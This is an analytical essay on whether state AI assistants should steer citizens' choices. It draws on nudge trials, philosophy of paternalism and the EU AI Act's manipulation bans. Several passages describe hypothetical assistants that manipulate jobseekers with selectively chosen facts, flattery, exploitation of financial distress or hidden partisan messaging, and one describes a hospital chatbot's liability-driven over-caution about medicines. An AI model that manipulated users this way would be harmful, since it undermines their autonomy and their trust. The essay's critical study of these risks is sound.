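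Unlike vaccination, which is a single act, saving energy means doing something every day. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week study of 233 students in Beijing dormitories. The same chatbot sent every student a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use. One group got the report as text and another as an image. A third group got the image plus suggestions that a language model wrote for each student, based on their recent use, their circumstances and their comments on earlier advice. The suggestions included an everyday scenario and an estimate of the savings.

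Students who got the suggestions used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room each day than those who got the text report, a cut of about a fifth. The image alone made almost no difference. The saving was 0.49 kWh compared with the image group, which is a cleaner comparison because only the suggestions differed. The students with suggestions also used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group, but a gap that size would occur by chance about 9% of the time. They used only 1 litre less than the image group, which could easily be luck. Li and colleagues think people find it easier to switch off a light than to cut short a warm shower.

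The participants were paid volunteers at one university, and the electricity result covers only the 169 who supplied enough usable data. They copied their own readings from the university's system, though the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity entries they could compare. The messages cost about $8 per student to generate and saved about $2 in utility bills, but model prices have fallen quickly since then, so the cost matters less than the result. The result is the best sign so far that a language model can improve on a standard nudge by working out what a particular person could do next.

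A similar test of exercise coaching found changes mainly in how people felt. *Bloom* (2025) compared an app with and without an AI coach, among 54 people over four weeks. Those with the coach reported enjoying activity more and believing more strongly in its benefits. The researchers concluded that AI coaches may be better at shifting the mindsets that come before a lasting change in behaviour.

### Does a voice or a face help?

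Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested whether the form of a chatbot matters. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of four animated characters, to type to a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The four characters, which spoke aloud, were a beluga whale, imitations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman.

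Everyone then chose between four pairs of products in a simulated shop. People who had talked to a character chose the greener product 0.4 to 0.6 more times out of four, on average, than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no such effect, although it had the same facts as the unnamed woman and similar instructions. None of the conversations changed how much of a study bonus people pledged to a climate cause.

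Only half the participants came back two months later, and some had repeated their conversation in the meantime. The whale group still made greener choices than people who had no conversation, but it was not clearly ahead of the groups that talked to other characters. Nobody bought anything, so the study is weak evidence about real shopping. It suggests, though, that a trial of a text assistant may not predict what happens after a department gives the same assistant a voice and a face.

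### When a chatbot steers by accident

A chatbot can change behaviour even when nobody running the service intends it to. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China, randomly offering some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The chatbot was meant to give information and guidance, not to reduce the use of medicines.

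In the conversation logs, the chatbot added a caution 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, and it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since recommending the wrong drug is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test.

Consultations changed in the same direction. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, but among everyone offered it, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. The share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the whole change in prescriptions came from patients who used the chatbot, using it cut their chance of getting one by 27 points.

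Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. A jobs assistant could develop a similar bias. If its supplier has trained it to be cautious about money, it might warn jobseekers about the cost of lorry driving lessons but give no such warning about care work, even though nobody in the department meant to favour either job.

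### Why the results do not form a league table

The table shows these results alongside the average for American nudge units. Gains in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Trial and setting | Comparison group | Outcome | Difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Linos: 241 government nudges, US | No message or the usual one | Doing what the agency wanted | +1.4 pp | About 60 days on average |
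| Brown and colleagues: 249,705 adults, Argentina | No message; a single message | COVID-19 dose on official record | +1.56 pp; +0.99 pp | 4 weeks |
| Hou and colleagues: 2,671 parents, Chinese schools | Usual promotion | HPV vaccination or booking | +5.3 pp | 2 weeks |
| Sehgal and colleagues: 1,297 parents, online in US, UK and Canada | Official leaflet; nothing | Stated intention; reported vaccination | No better than the leaflet; no detectable rise in vaccination | 45 days |
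| Wang and colleagues: 100 older people, Hong Kong | Separate survey group, not randomised | Flu jab with receipt | 33% v 15% | 3 months |
| Li and colleagues: 233 students, Beijing dormitories | Text report on energy use | Electricity use | −0.56 kWh per room-day | 5 weeks |
| Chen and colleagues: over 10,000 hospital visits, China | No chatbot | Receiving a prescription | −4.6 pp | The next visit |
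| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: 576 adults, online in US | No conversation | Greener choices out of 4, simulated | Text 0; voiced characters +0.4 to +0.6 | Immediate |

A chatbot's measured effect can depend more on the outcome chosen than on the chatbot itself. In the Chinese school trial, the chatbot increased conversations with a health professional by 31 percentage points, vaccinations or bookings by 5.3, and recorded vaccinations by 1.2, but had roughly no effect on willingness to vaccinate. A jobs department would similarly have to choose whether to count clicks on a course page, applications, first-day attendance or jobs.

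The comparison group matters just as much. In the three-country trial, the standard chat raised parents' ratings by 12 points compared with no message, but ratings were about 1 point lower than with the leaflet. A government that already sends letters needs to know what a chatbot adds to them. Among the trials of take-up covered here, only the Argentine one measured that using official records of what people did.

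The trials also differ in how willing people were to take part. In Argentina and in many nudge-unit trials, the agency contacted people who had not signed up for anything. The Chinese parents had agreed to join a study on the recommendation of their child's teacher, and the Beijing students had agreed to report their meter readings every day. People who agree to such things are easier to influence than the average person on a mailing list. It is also easier to lower a rate of 87% than to raise a rate of 0.7% among people who have already ignored several campaigns.

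Finally, the 1.4-point average includes unsuccessful trials, while each of the other rows is a single published study. Nobody has assembled a complete record of government chatbot trials, and the published ones may overstate chatbots' effects, as journal articles did with nudges.

### How many people does a chat have to reach?

A chat can have a larger effect than a letter on each person who uses it and still change what fewer people do, because people have to open the chat. To match the letter, the share of people who open the chat must equal the letter's effect divided by the chat's effect.

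If a letter to 100,000 jobseekers raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points, 1,400 more people enrol on courses. A chat that raises enrolment by 5.3 points among the people it engages would have to engage about 26,400 of those jobseekers, or 26%, to match that.

The answer depends heavily on which trial supplies the chat's effect.

| Gain from the chat | Reach needed to match a letter that adds 1.4 pp | Reach needed to match a letter that adds 0.49 pp, the average for work and education |
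|---|---|---|
| 5.3 pp (Chinese schools, vaccinated or booked) | 26% | 9% |
| 1.56 pp (Argentina, on official record) | 90% | 31% |
| 1.2 pp (Chinese schools, vaccinated only) | Cannot match it | 40% |

The 5.3-point figure includes some people who ignored the chatbot. Hou and colleagues could confirm that 81% of the parents in the chatbot group used it. If the others were unaffected, the gain among users was about 6.5 points. A chat with that effect would need 22% of jobseekers to use it.

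State assistants are far from that. Only a little over 1% of the GOV.UK app's registered users had tried GOV.UK Chat before its public launch. At that rate, a chat that added 5.3 points would put about 70 extra people per 100,000 on courses, compared with 1,400 for the letter. Use has grown since the launch, but it would have to reach nearly twenty times the pre-launch level for the chat to match the letter. The hospital in China got 17% of patients to use its chatbot by offering it just before an appointment, when they had an obvious reason to want it. At 17%, a chat would need to add 8.2 points per user to match the letter.

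The average effect also tends to shrink as an assistant reaches more people. The first people to use a training assistant will mostly be those already thinking about training, who are the easiest to help. Later users will tend to be less interested, so doubling the number of users would probably not double the number of enrolments.

A department can use a letter and a chatbot together. The Argentine chatbot had the reach of a letter because it started with a message to everybody's phone. About 25% of people clicked through that first message, and only 3,705 of the 83,235 in the group, or 4.5%, completed every step. The chatbot still beat the single message across the whole group, perhaps because some people needed only the address of a clinic and left once they had it. A letter or text that links to an assistant could work in the same way for a training course. If the effect were the same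 as in Argentina, adding the conversation would raise take-up by about 1 percentage point over the message alone, or 1,000 people in every 100,000.

### If the assistant becomes the main route

An assistant needs a smaller effect per user to match the letter if jobseekers have to use it to report their earnings, book appointments or ask about a payment. If 80% of them use it, it needs to add only 1.75 percentage points per user, which is close to what the menu-based chatbot achieved in Argentina.

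Jobseekers may use the assistant without discussing training, though. Velez and colleagues found that basic income never came up for 40% of the users their chatbot was meant to persuade. If the same share of jobseekers who used the assistant never discussed training, the chat would reach 48% of jobseekers and need to add 2.9 points to match the letter. A department could close that gap by having the assistant raise training with everyone who logs in, but that would interrupt people who came to sort out a late payment.

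Unintended leanings would also affect far more people. The hospital chatbot's caution about medicines reached one patient in six. If every jobseeker used one assistant, a slight tendency to describe care work more warmly than bookkeeping could shift thousands of applications, whether or not the department wanted more carers.

Wider use of chatbots would still leave some people out. The people in Hong Kong who gave up at the login screen lost a source of advice about flu jabs, but they could still ask a doctor. If a chatbot is the main way to get help, a jobseeker who can't log in may miss both the training offer and the payment.

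## Is it wrong for a state assistant to steer a citizen's choice?

Steering a citizen's choice is not always wrong, and an assistant cannot avoid some of it. But the usual defence of nudging applies much better to the order in which an assistant lists options than to a ten-minute argument for one of them. A government also needs a stronger justification than most advisers do, because it can penalise the people it advises.

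In this debate, paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and autonomy means self-rule, including control over how you weigh your options as well as which one you pick. Philosophers also argue about manipulation but have not agreed on a definition. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, lists theories that tie it to deception, harm or damage to a person's reasoning, but thinks it is more useful to look at what each kind of nudge does.

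### The case for allowing it

Cass Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudging in general. The philosopher Philipp Koralus quotes the argument, from Sunstein's 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). In steps, it is:

1. People always choose in some setting, and the setting affects what they choose.
2. It makes no sense to condemn something that nobody can avoid.
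3. So nudging can't be wrong in general, although particular nudges can be.

Sunstein rules out nudges with illegitimate aims, such as keeping the current government in power or helping powerful private groups. He also says officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulating them.

Lichtenberg supports the first step with a story from the legal scholar William Simon. Early in his career, Simon advised a woman he calls Mrs Jones on whether to accept a plea deal after she was charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. He wanted the decision to be hers, so he listed the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that "it wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but she took the deal after a more experienced colleague went through the same considerations with her. The colleague put the drawbacks of a trial last, said slightly more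 about the remote chance of jail and left out the remark about justice.

This is only one case, and the colleague had also stared in disbelief at her first answer. But a jobseeker who asks an assistant about courses is in much the same position as Mrs Jones. Both depend on a better-informed adviser, who has to end on one point or another.

Koralus replies that many ways of presenting a choice lead to roughly the same results, so influence is less common than Sunstein implies. The government trials support him, since the median nudge added only half a percentage point. He also replies that unplanned influence differs from planned influence. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew up without a planner, so the need for a layout doesn't prove the need for urban planning. Similarly, some course has to come first, but nobody has to decide that it should be care work, since the software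 can shuffle the order for each person.

The claim that steering is unavoidable holds for how an assistant orders and words the options, but not for arguing in favour of one. If the jobseeker asks what is good about care work, the assistant has to choose which reasons to give. But when she says that care work does not appeal to her, it could accept that and tell her more about bookkeeping. If it returns to care work two messages later, it does so because someone wrote instructions that allow it, and they could have written different ones.

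A separate defence of nudging is that it leaves people free. If every option stays open and about equally easy to choose, anyone who dislikes the nudge can ignore it. This defence works well for a list, where the jobseeker can tap on bookkeeping as easily as on care work, but less well for a form with the care course already selected. As Koralus says about pension defaults, some people stick with a default because they never notice they had a choice.

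### Can an assistant serve each person's own aims?

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) describes "choice engines", AI tools that ask people about themselves and what they want, then recommend options. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. He argues that people often choose badly by their own standards because they lack information or care too little about the future. A nudge that is the same for everyone often misses the people who need it, as the drink labels did. An AI can fit its advice to each person and leave every option open, so it could make people better off without taking away their freedom.

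Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One that just offers a menu need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before someone picks a pension with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one might block that pension. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that personalised engines can respect people's dignity and autonomy, but warns that self-interested designers could misuse them.

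Suppose the jobseeker tells the assistant that she wants steady pay and no night shifts, and that she needs to be home when school finishes. If the assistant ranks the three courses by those aims, it is doing what she asked, even if the care course comes first. The department, however, prefers care work because it wants more staff in local care homes. That would mainly benefit other people, so the department can't defend a push towards care work by saying that it is correcting her mistakes.

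Sunstein suggests that a choice engine for cars could include the cost of climate damage and let buyers see the ranking with and without it. An assistant helping someone choose a training course could likewise show which course best matches what she asked for, and show separately where the area is short of workers. She might want to help fill a shortage, which also affects her chances of being hired. An elected government is entitled to ask for her help, as long as it does not present the request as advice about what is best for her.

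A citizen's own aims are harder to identify when she hasn't thought them through. Sunstein and Thaler's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein asks whether this means the judgement people actually make, or the one they would make with full information and no biases. The economist Robert Sugden objects that relying on what people would prefer under those conditions is plainly paternalistic, because somebody else has to work out what that is, but Sunstein disagrees.

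Brendan McCord makes a similar argument against *Liberal AI* in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He argues that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, so it sets the standard by which it judges the person. If the jobseeker dislikes care work because she thinks it pays less than it does, the assistant can tell her the real pay and let her decide whether that matters. But if it treats the dislike itself as short-sighted, it replaces her judgement with its own. An assistant can reduce this risk by stating the aims it is working from and asking her to correct them. This won't catch every error, but it lets her make the final decision.

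### Do nudges bypass people's reasoning?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a well-known case against nudging in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A government should treat its citizens as people who direct their own lives, so it should be reluctant to influence them by anything except reasons.
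2. Many nudges work by exploiting flaws in how people decide, such as inertia or an exaggerated fear of loss.
3. So these nudges reduce people's control over their own thinking, even though every option is still open.

Hausman and Welch call organised efforts of this kind "disrespectful social control". They imagine a government that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. They think this might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because those drivers at least know about the pressure and decide how to respond.

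They make exceptions for unavoidable influence and for measures like cooling-off periods, which counteract a weakness without pushing people towards a particular option.

So their argument applies to some of the assistant's nudges much more than to others. A form with the care course already ticked relies on the jobseeker's inertia, which is what they object to. A warning that she will lose her free place plays on her fear of loss, although she needs to know about the deadline if it is real. A reminder that applications for all three courses close on Friday is close to a cooling-off period, since it makes up for forgetfulness and leaves the choice to her. A reminder about the care course alone does push her a little.

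Lichtenberg replies that people often want incompatible things. Someone in a cafeteria may want both the cake and a long, healthy life, so putting the salad first doesn't clearly go against her will. This is a good answer for a jobseeker who wants to retrain but keeps putting off the form. It doesn't help if she has no wish to work in care, because then the nudge isn't helping her act on one of her own desires over another. Lichtenberg also points out that companies will keep nudging people even if governments stop.

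The legal scholar Karen Yeung thinks data makes the problem worse. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), she compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps offers each driver a route, tracks the driver and works out a new route if the driver ignores the first. Yeung calls nudges that adapt like this "hypernudges". They respond to the person's behaviour, send data back to the designer and are adjusted using patterns across the whole population. She was writing mainly about technology companies, but a government assistant that remembers conversations could do all of this.

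Google Maps also counts against her argument, though, because the driver chooses the destination. If the jobseeker has asked for work that fits around school hours, an assistant that keeps adjusting its suggestions is helping her find it. But if the department has decided she should go into care work, the assistant can use the same technology to try a new way to persuade her every time she says no.

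### Can an argument made of true facts be manipulative?

An assistant that argues from facts seems to escape Hausman and Welch's objection, because they recommend using facts and valid arguments. They accept that a persuader may succeed through a warm smile or an air of authority. They care whether the persuader aims to offer reasons or to get people to do what they themselves do not judge to be best.

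But true facts can still mislead if somebody selects them for their effect. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in Ethiopia in which researchers showed villagers documentaries about people nearby who had escaped poverty through hard work. The films were factual and led to small increases in saving and school enrolment. The researchers could equally have filmed people who worked hard and stayed poor. Lichtenberg thinks it would be odd to insist on showing the failures too, and concludes that informing and nudging are hard to separate. She may be right about a film meant to raise hopes, but it seems reasonable for someone choosing between three courses to expect the dropout rate as well as the success stories.

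A true fact can also steer someone by triggering an impulse. Koralus imagines a hurried customer of a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables. An accurate banner shows today's most popular dish, and the customer orders that instead for fear of missing out, a choice they would not defend on reflection. Telling the jobseeker that most local people who retrained went into care work could have the same effect.

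The number of facts matters too, since AI seems to persuade partly by making so many claims. The jobseeker is still reasoning if she weighs each one, but if the length of the list persuades her, it works through a mental shortcut, as a default does, and Hausman and Welch's objection applies again. Nobody yet knows which happens more, so a department can't assume that an argument is respectful just because it is accurate.

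The assistant shouldn't withhold facts from an adult because they might sway her, since that is also paternalistic. If she asks for everything about the care course, she should get it. But the assistant shouldn't pile up facts she did not ask for because they make her more likely to enrol. One check is whether it would treat bookkeeping the same way. If it gives thirty points for care work and two for bookkeeping, it is making a sales pitch, even if every point is accurate.

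The assistant's instructions therefore matter more than whether it uses facts. If it is told to get her onto the care course, it will choose facts likely to persuade her. If it is told to help her decide well, it might choose many of the same facts, but it would also tell her about the lifting, the weekend shifts and the people who left within a year.

### What happens when one assistant steers millions of people?

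Most objections to nudging are about what it does to the individual. Koralus is also worried about what happens to a whole society. His argument is roughly:

1. Societies discover their mistakes because many people try different things and learn from the results, as they do in science and in markets.
2. An assistant that steers people relies on a model of what is good for them, and the more decisions go through it, the fewer people try anything that the model rules out.
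3. So steering on a large scale makes mistakes harder to discover, even when the people behind it mean well.

He gives pensions as an example. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a pension based on their salary and did not have to plan for retirement. Accepting what they were given was sensible then, but it became a bad habit once the rules changed and they had to plan for themselves. A default that works today might leave people similarly unprepared.

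If a department wrongly forecasts that care work will have the most vacancies, and its assistant steers tens of thousands of jobseekers that way, too many people will train for the same job. Fewer will try other work, so it will be harder to discover that something else would have been better. In *Hot nudges on hazy landscapes*, Devereaux (2025) uses a theoretical model to make a similar argument, that automated nudges that learn from personal data can worsen planners' lack of knowledge when society keeps changing.

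Koralus adds that personalisation makes nudges harder to challenge. People who all get the same letter can discuss it and complain to a newspaper, but nobody can see the pattern when every jobseeker gets a different conversation. He thinks a general warning that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner.

McCord worries that people will lose the skill of choosing. He draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use. He cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on a later exam without it. The result is a good reason to worry about learning maths, but most people choose a training course only a few times in their lives, so they get little practice at it anyway. The concern is stronger for an assistant that people consult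 every week about money, health and work.

This problem is more serious when more decisions go through one assistant and when that assistant steers people more strongly. At present, few people use state assistants, and a nudge that changes the mind of one person in seventy will leave plenty of variety in people's choices. An assistant can also support the learning that Koralus wants to protect by spreading what people have learned, for example by telling jobseekers how 5,000 former trainees got on. But his argument is stronger against persuasion by argument, which influences people much more, and against an assistant that jobseekers have to use.

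Koralus would like AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions, then accepts that they may reach a different answer. With the jobseeker, the assistant might ask whether it is the pay, the hours or the work itself that puts her off care work. This doesn't guarantee neutrality, because questions can be loaded too. Koralus also wants users to own and control their AI, to protect it from pressure by companies and governments. A department could copy the tutor's method, but users would not own or control an assistant that the department runs itself.

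### Is there a middle way?

Calboli and Engelen (2025), in *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, accept nudges that help people reach their own goals, a view known as means paternalism. They think AI could help by working out what each person wants and choosing the type of nudge that person responds to. However, they argue that governments can't simply copy the success of businesses. They expect AI nudges to be less effective in public policy and to have more serious consequences when they go wrong.

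A jobs department may not find out for a year whether a course it recommended led to work, and a bad recommendation could waste months of the jobseeker's time. A film service, by comparison, finds out within hours whether its recommendation worked, and a bad one wastes an evening. The department can measure enrolment quickly, so its system would probably learn to increase enrolment.

Matching nudges to people's weaknesses is also risky even when the goal is their own. If the assistant learns that the jobseeker responds to warnings about loss, it could use them to get her to an interview she wants to attend. Hausman and Welch would still object, because the assistant would be using a weakness to influence her. Krpan and Urbaník (2021), in *From libertarian paternalism to liberalism*, offer a way round this by letting people choose both the behaviour they want to change and the tool for changing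 it. The jobseeker could ask the assistant to chase her every day until she has applied for something. That would be more like hiring a coach than being nudged by the state, provided her consent was genuine.

Other researchers would rather have governments teach citizens than steer them. They favor boosts, which are interventions that build a person's own skill at deciding. According to Krpan and Urbaník, Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed boosting as an alternative to nudging in 2017. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Boosting*, argue that people are better at making decisions than supporters of nudging assume. They also see boosts as an answer to the complaint that nudging relies on the people in charge being benevolent. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, argue for a wider shift toward boosts.

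The assistant could boost the jobseeker's skills by teaching her to ask three questions about any course: how many people finish it, how many of those get a job in that field, and who collected the figures. If the care course has poor results, she can then spot them, even if the department would like her to choose it. The main moral advantage of a boost is that she can use it to challenge the department that provided it.

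Boosts take time and effort, though, and many people don't want a lesson. If applications close tomorrow, a reminder will help a jobseeker more. A department that teaches people to budget on a low income, but never how to challenge a benefit decision, is also still steering them through its choice of what to teach. But an assistant could offer a boost alongside a reminder, and anyone who ignored the boost would lose nothing.

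Colin-Jaeger and Dold (2025), in *Individual autonomy and public deliberation in behavioural public policy*, think the debate has focused too much on individual choices. They distinguish three meanings of autonomy: freedom to choose, the ability to act effectively on your goals, and the ability to reason about what your goals should be. To support the third, they suggest mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to discuss a public question. The groups would also discuss institutions and rules, instead of having experts redesign one choice at a time.

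A group of jobseekers, care workers and employers could, for example, decide whether the assistant may favour jobs with staff shortages, and how it should tell people about this. They might also ask why care homes can't find staff, which could lead to a discussion of pay. They couldn't practically vote on every sentence the assistant writes, and their approval wouldn't make it right to pester someone who has said no. But it would give the assistant's aims more legitimacy than a decision by a small team inside the department.

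### Why a government is a special case

A British case from 2013 shows how a nudge can change when it comes from an office that controls people's income. Jobcentres were asking unemployed people to take "My Strengths", an online test from the Behavioural Insights Team. It told them that they had strengths such as "originality" and "love of learning". In *Why Downing Street psychologists lied to jobseekers*, Stone (2013) reported that the results apparently had nothing to do with people's answers, and suggested that the team may have been trying to build their confidence.

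Walker, the blogger who exposed the test, reported that jobseekers had to take it or risk losing their benefits. Officials denied that it was compulsory, though letters had warned claimants that they could lose money if they did not comply. The American institute that devised the questions said that the test had failed scientific validation and that the institute had refused the unit permission to use it (Hern, 2013, *Bogus psychometric tests for jobseekers were used without permission*).

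Flattery from the benefits office, backed by a possible penalty, insults jobseekers and could mislead them about which jobs would suit them, whereas flattery from a magazine quiz does no harm. A chatbot could flatter them much more smoothly by telling every hesitant jobseeker that she sounds like a natural carer.

A department's power to penalise people weakens the argument that they are free to refuse its suggestions. If the department's assistant suggests the care course three times, the jobseeker may reasonably wonder whether her work coach will hear that she turned it down. She might enrol out of fear, even if nobody intended a threat.

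The department also has records about her child and her last job, which she had no real choice about supplying because she needed her benefits. A friend might know the same facts and use them to argue for the care course, but the friend did not get them by controlling her income. It could be very helpful for the department to use the records to find her a job with school-hours shifts, but it would be harder to justify using the same facts to work out which argument she will find hardest to resist.

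Yeung considers a cafeteria that displays healthy food more prominently and puts up a sign explaining this. She thinks the sign may be enough to make the nudge acceptable, particularly if customers can eat somewhere else. But someone who dislikes how Universal Credit's assistant talks to her can't claim the benefit elsewhere.

Finally, a government may save money when people claim less. The "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks that Sunstein recommends as protection against bad choices become sludge when they make it harder for people to claim money they are owed. An assistant can create sludge without refusing a claim or saying anything false. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to £500 each towards childcare while they train, and the assistant mentions the grant only at the end of a long answer. If that lowers claims by one percentage point, the department saves £500,000, which looks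 like good budgeting.

There is no evidence that any state assistant does this now, and GOV.UK Chat's stated aims include helping people find money they are owed. Governments also have duties that companies lack. They answer to voters and courts, and they are supposed to serve people who will never be profitable customers. It is therefore reasonable to trust them with some kinds of advice, but not to rely on their good intentions when helping people would cost the government money.

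### Who decides what the assistant is for?

The economist Edward Glaeser warned in a 2006 article for the Cato Institute that governments have a strong incentive to misuse any system built for persuasion, mostly to stay in power. His point applies more strongly to a chatbot that can talk to millions of people at once.

Partisan steering does not have to mention an election. Suppose that six weeks before polling day, the jobseeker asks about training, and the assistant opens by crediting the government's generous new skills guarantee. The guarantee may be real and she may be glad to hear about it, but the same opening in 100,000 conversations amounts to campaign advertising at public expense. A minister could also have the assistant bring up a popular new grant but mention a benefit cut only when people ask. Most of the persuasion that researchers have measured fades within months, but it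 could still influence a vote held a week later.

Yeung discusses a similar danger on social media, where a platform could quietly shape what users see to influence how they vote. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain named this "digital gerrymandering". Sunstein's own rules forbid nudges that help keep a government in power, so supporters and critics of nudging agree on this. But the rule is hard to apply because ministers can usually describe a partisan message as public information, and some messages are both.

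Filling vacancies in care homes is a more legitimate aim, because an elected government is responsible for looking after old and disabled people. But ministers also want unemployment figures to fall, and a jobseeker who starts a course may no longer be counted as unemployed, even if the course doesn't help her. An assistant acting in her interest would sometimes advise her to wait for something better.

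The company that supplies the model also has influence. bidt, a German research institute, notes that governments usually need private companies for data-driven nudging, and argues that this shifts power further away from individuals. A supplier decides how cautious, friendly or persistent its model is, often before any department has seen it. The Chinese hospital chatbot's caution about medicines shows that these traits can change what people do even if nobody at the public service wants that. A supplier may also have commercial interests. If a department pays by the amount of use, the supplier earns more from longer conversations. A company that sells AI training could gain if its model's answers favoured digital courses.

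Other companies will try to influence the answers. Koralus points out that firms already pay consultants to help them appear in ChatGPT's responses. If an assistant searched the open web, a private lorry-driving school could rewrite its pages to make the assistant more likely to recommend it. GOV.UK Chat is better protected because it answers only from official pages, but a jobs service that lists outside courses would have to use material from the people selling them.

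It may therefore be hard to say who steered the jobseeker towards care work. The minister may have asked only for more people in jobs, the department may have written neutral instructions, and the supplier may never have thought about care homes. The department should still answer for the result, because it chose the supplier, can change the instructions, and is the only one of the three she can complain to about her benefits.

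## What does existing law allow?

Existing law in the European Union, Britain and the United States allows a government assistant to nudge citizens in most ways. It restricts party-political messages, some uses of personal records, and manipulation that causes serious harm. Hardly any rules cover the order in which an assistant lists courses, or a long, accurate argument for one of them.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

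Only the EU has a law that bans manipulative AI as such. Its AI Act does not apply to a British department serving people in Britain, so suppose for now that the jobseeker lives in Dublin and uses an Irish state assistant. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI tools for making child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but did not change the rules on manipulation.

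Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if four things are true: it uses a certain kind of technique, the technique impairs a person's ability to decide, this materially distorts what they do, and significant harm is likely to result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each element, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

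The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include flashing an image too fast for anyone to notice and, in the Commission's view, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and the Commission's examples include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. A form with the care course already ticked could arguably count because it exploits inertia, and so could an argument built from the jobseeker's records. A truthful reminder about a deadline almost certainly would not count.

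Deception means presenting false or misleading information. If the assistant accidentally generates a false job-placement rate, the department may have a defence, provided it warned users about mistakes and built in safeguards. The European Commission is stricter in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections, and advice about training courses could well count as education. A department could also break the ban without anyone intending manipulation, if its model learned manipulative behaviour during its training and nobody took suitable precautions.

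The technique must also "appreciably" impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. A list with care work at the top gives the jobseeker the options and their risks and benefits, though perhaps not how the assistant might affect her behaviour. An assistant that never mentions bookkeeping, or keeps avoiding her questions about heavy lifting, is much closer to impairing her ability to make an informed decision.

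Material distortion means that a substantial influence causes a person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The average government nudge changes what only about one person in seventy does, but that figure doesn't determine whether the influence is substantial. The European Commission borrows its test from consumer law, under which authorities judge how an average member of the group would react and do not have to prove that a given percentage of people changed their minds. When the manipulation is personalised, authorities can look at its effect on one individual.

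Most public-interest nudges would probably fall outside the ban because they don't cause significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the jobseeker starts a free course, dislikes it and leaves after two weeks, she has lost some time. If the assistant misleads her into turning down a steady job or borrowing thousands of pounds for lorry-driving lessons, the harm is much more likely to count as significant.

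An assistant can influence people without their knowledge and remain legal under Article 5(1)(a), as long as the outcome is good for them or at least not very bad. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. In another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. The ban covers this chatbot even if the company meant well.

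### Exploiting a jobseeker's situation

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the AI materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment can be such a situation, so a jobseeker may be protected. It doesn't count loneliness, because anyone can be lonely.

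Helping unemployed people is not exploitation, and the European Commission says the ban does not cover systems that improve disadvantaged people's skills or help them take part in the economy. But suppose the assistant learns that people who have just missed a rent payment agree to almost anything, and it makes use of their situation by offering them the care course that week. If many of them then lose money or a better job, the department would have a serious legal problem. The harm may not have to be as great as it would for other people, since the Commission thinks harm that most adults could tolerate can be significant for a vulnerable group.

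### Steering that is neither persuasion nor banned

The European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which the system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and helps people weigh it. A department that hides its preference for care work does not meet that description. That alone does not make the assistant illegal, because the department breaks neither ban unless significant harm is likely.

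Other laws cover much of this middle ground in the private sector. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface designs on online platforms. But consumer law protects people from traders, and a department that gives free advice about training is not normally a trader. A state chatbot that doesn't publish its users' content is not an online platform either. The AI Act's high threshold therefore leaves a larger gap for governments than for companies.

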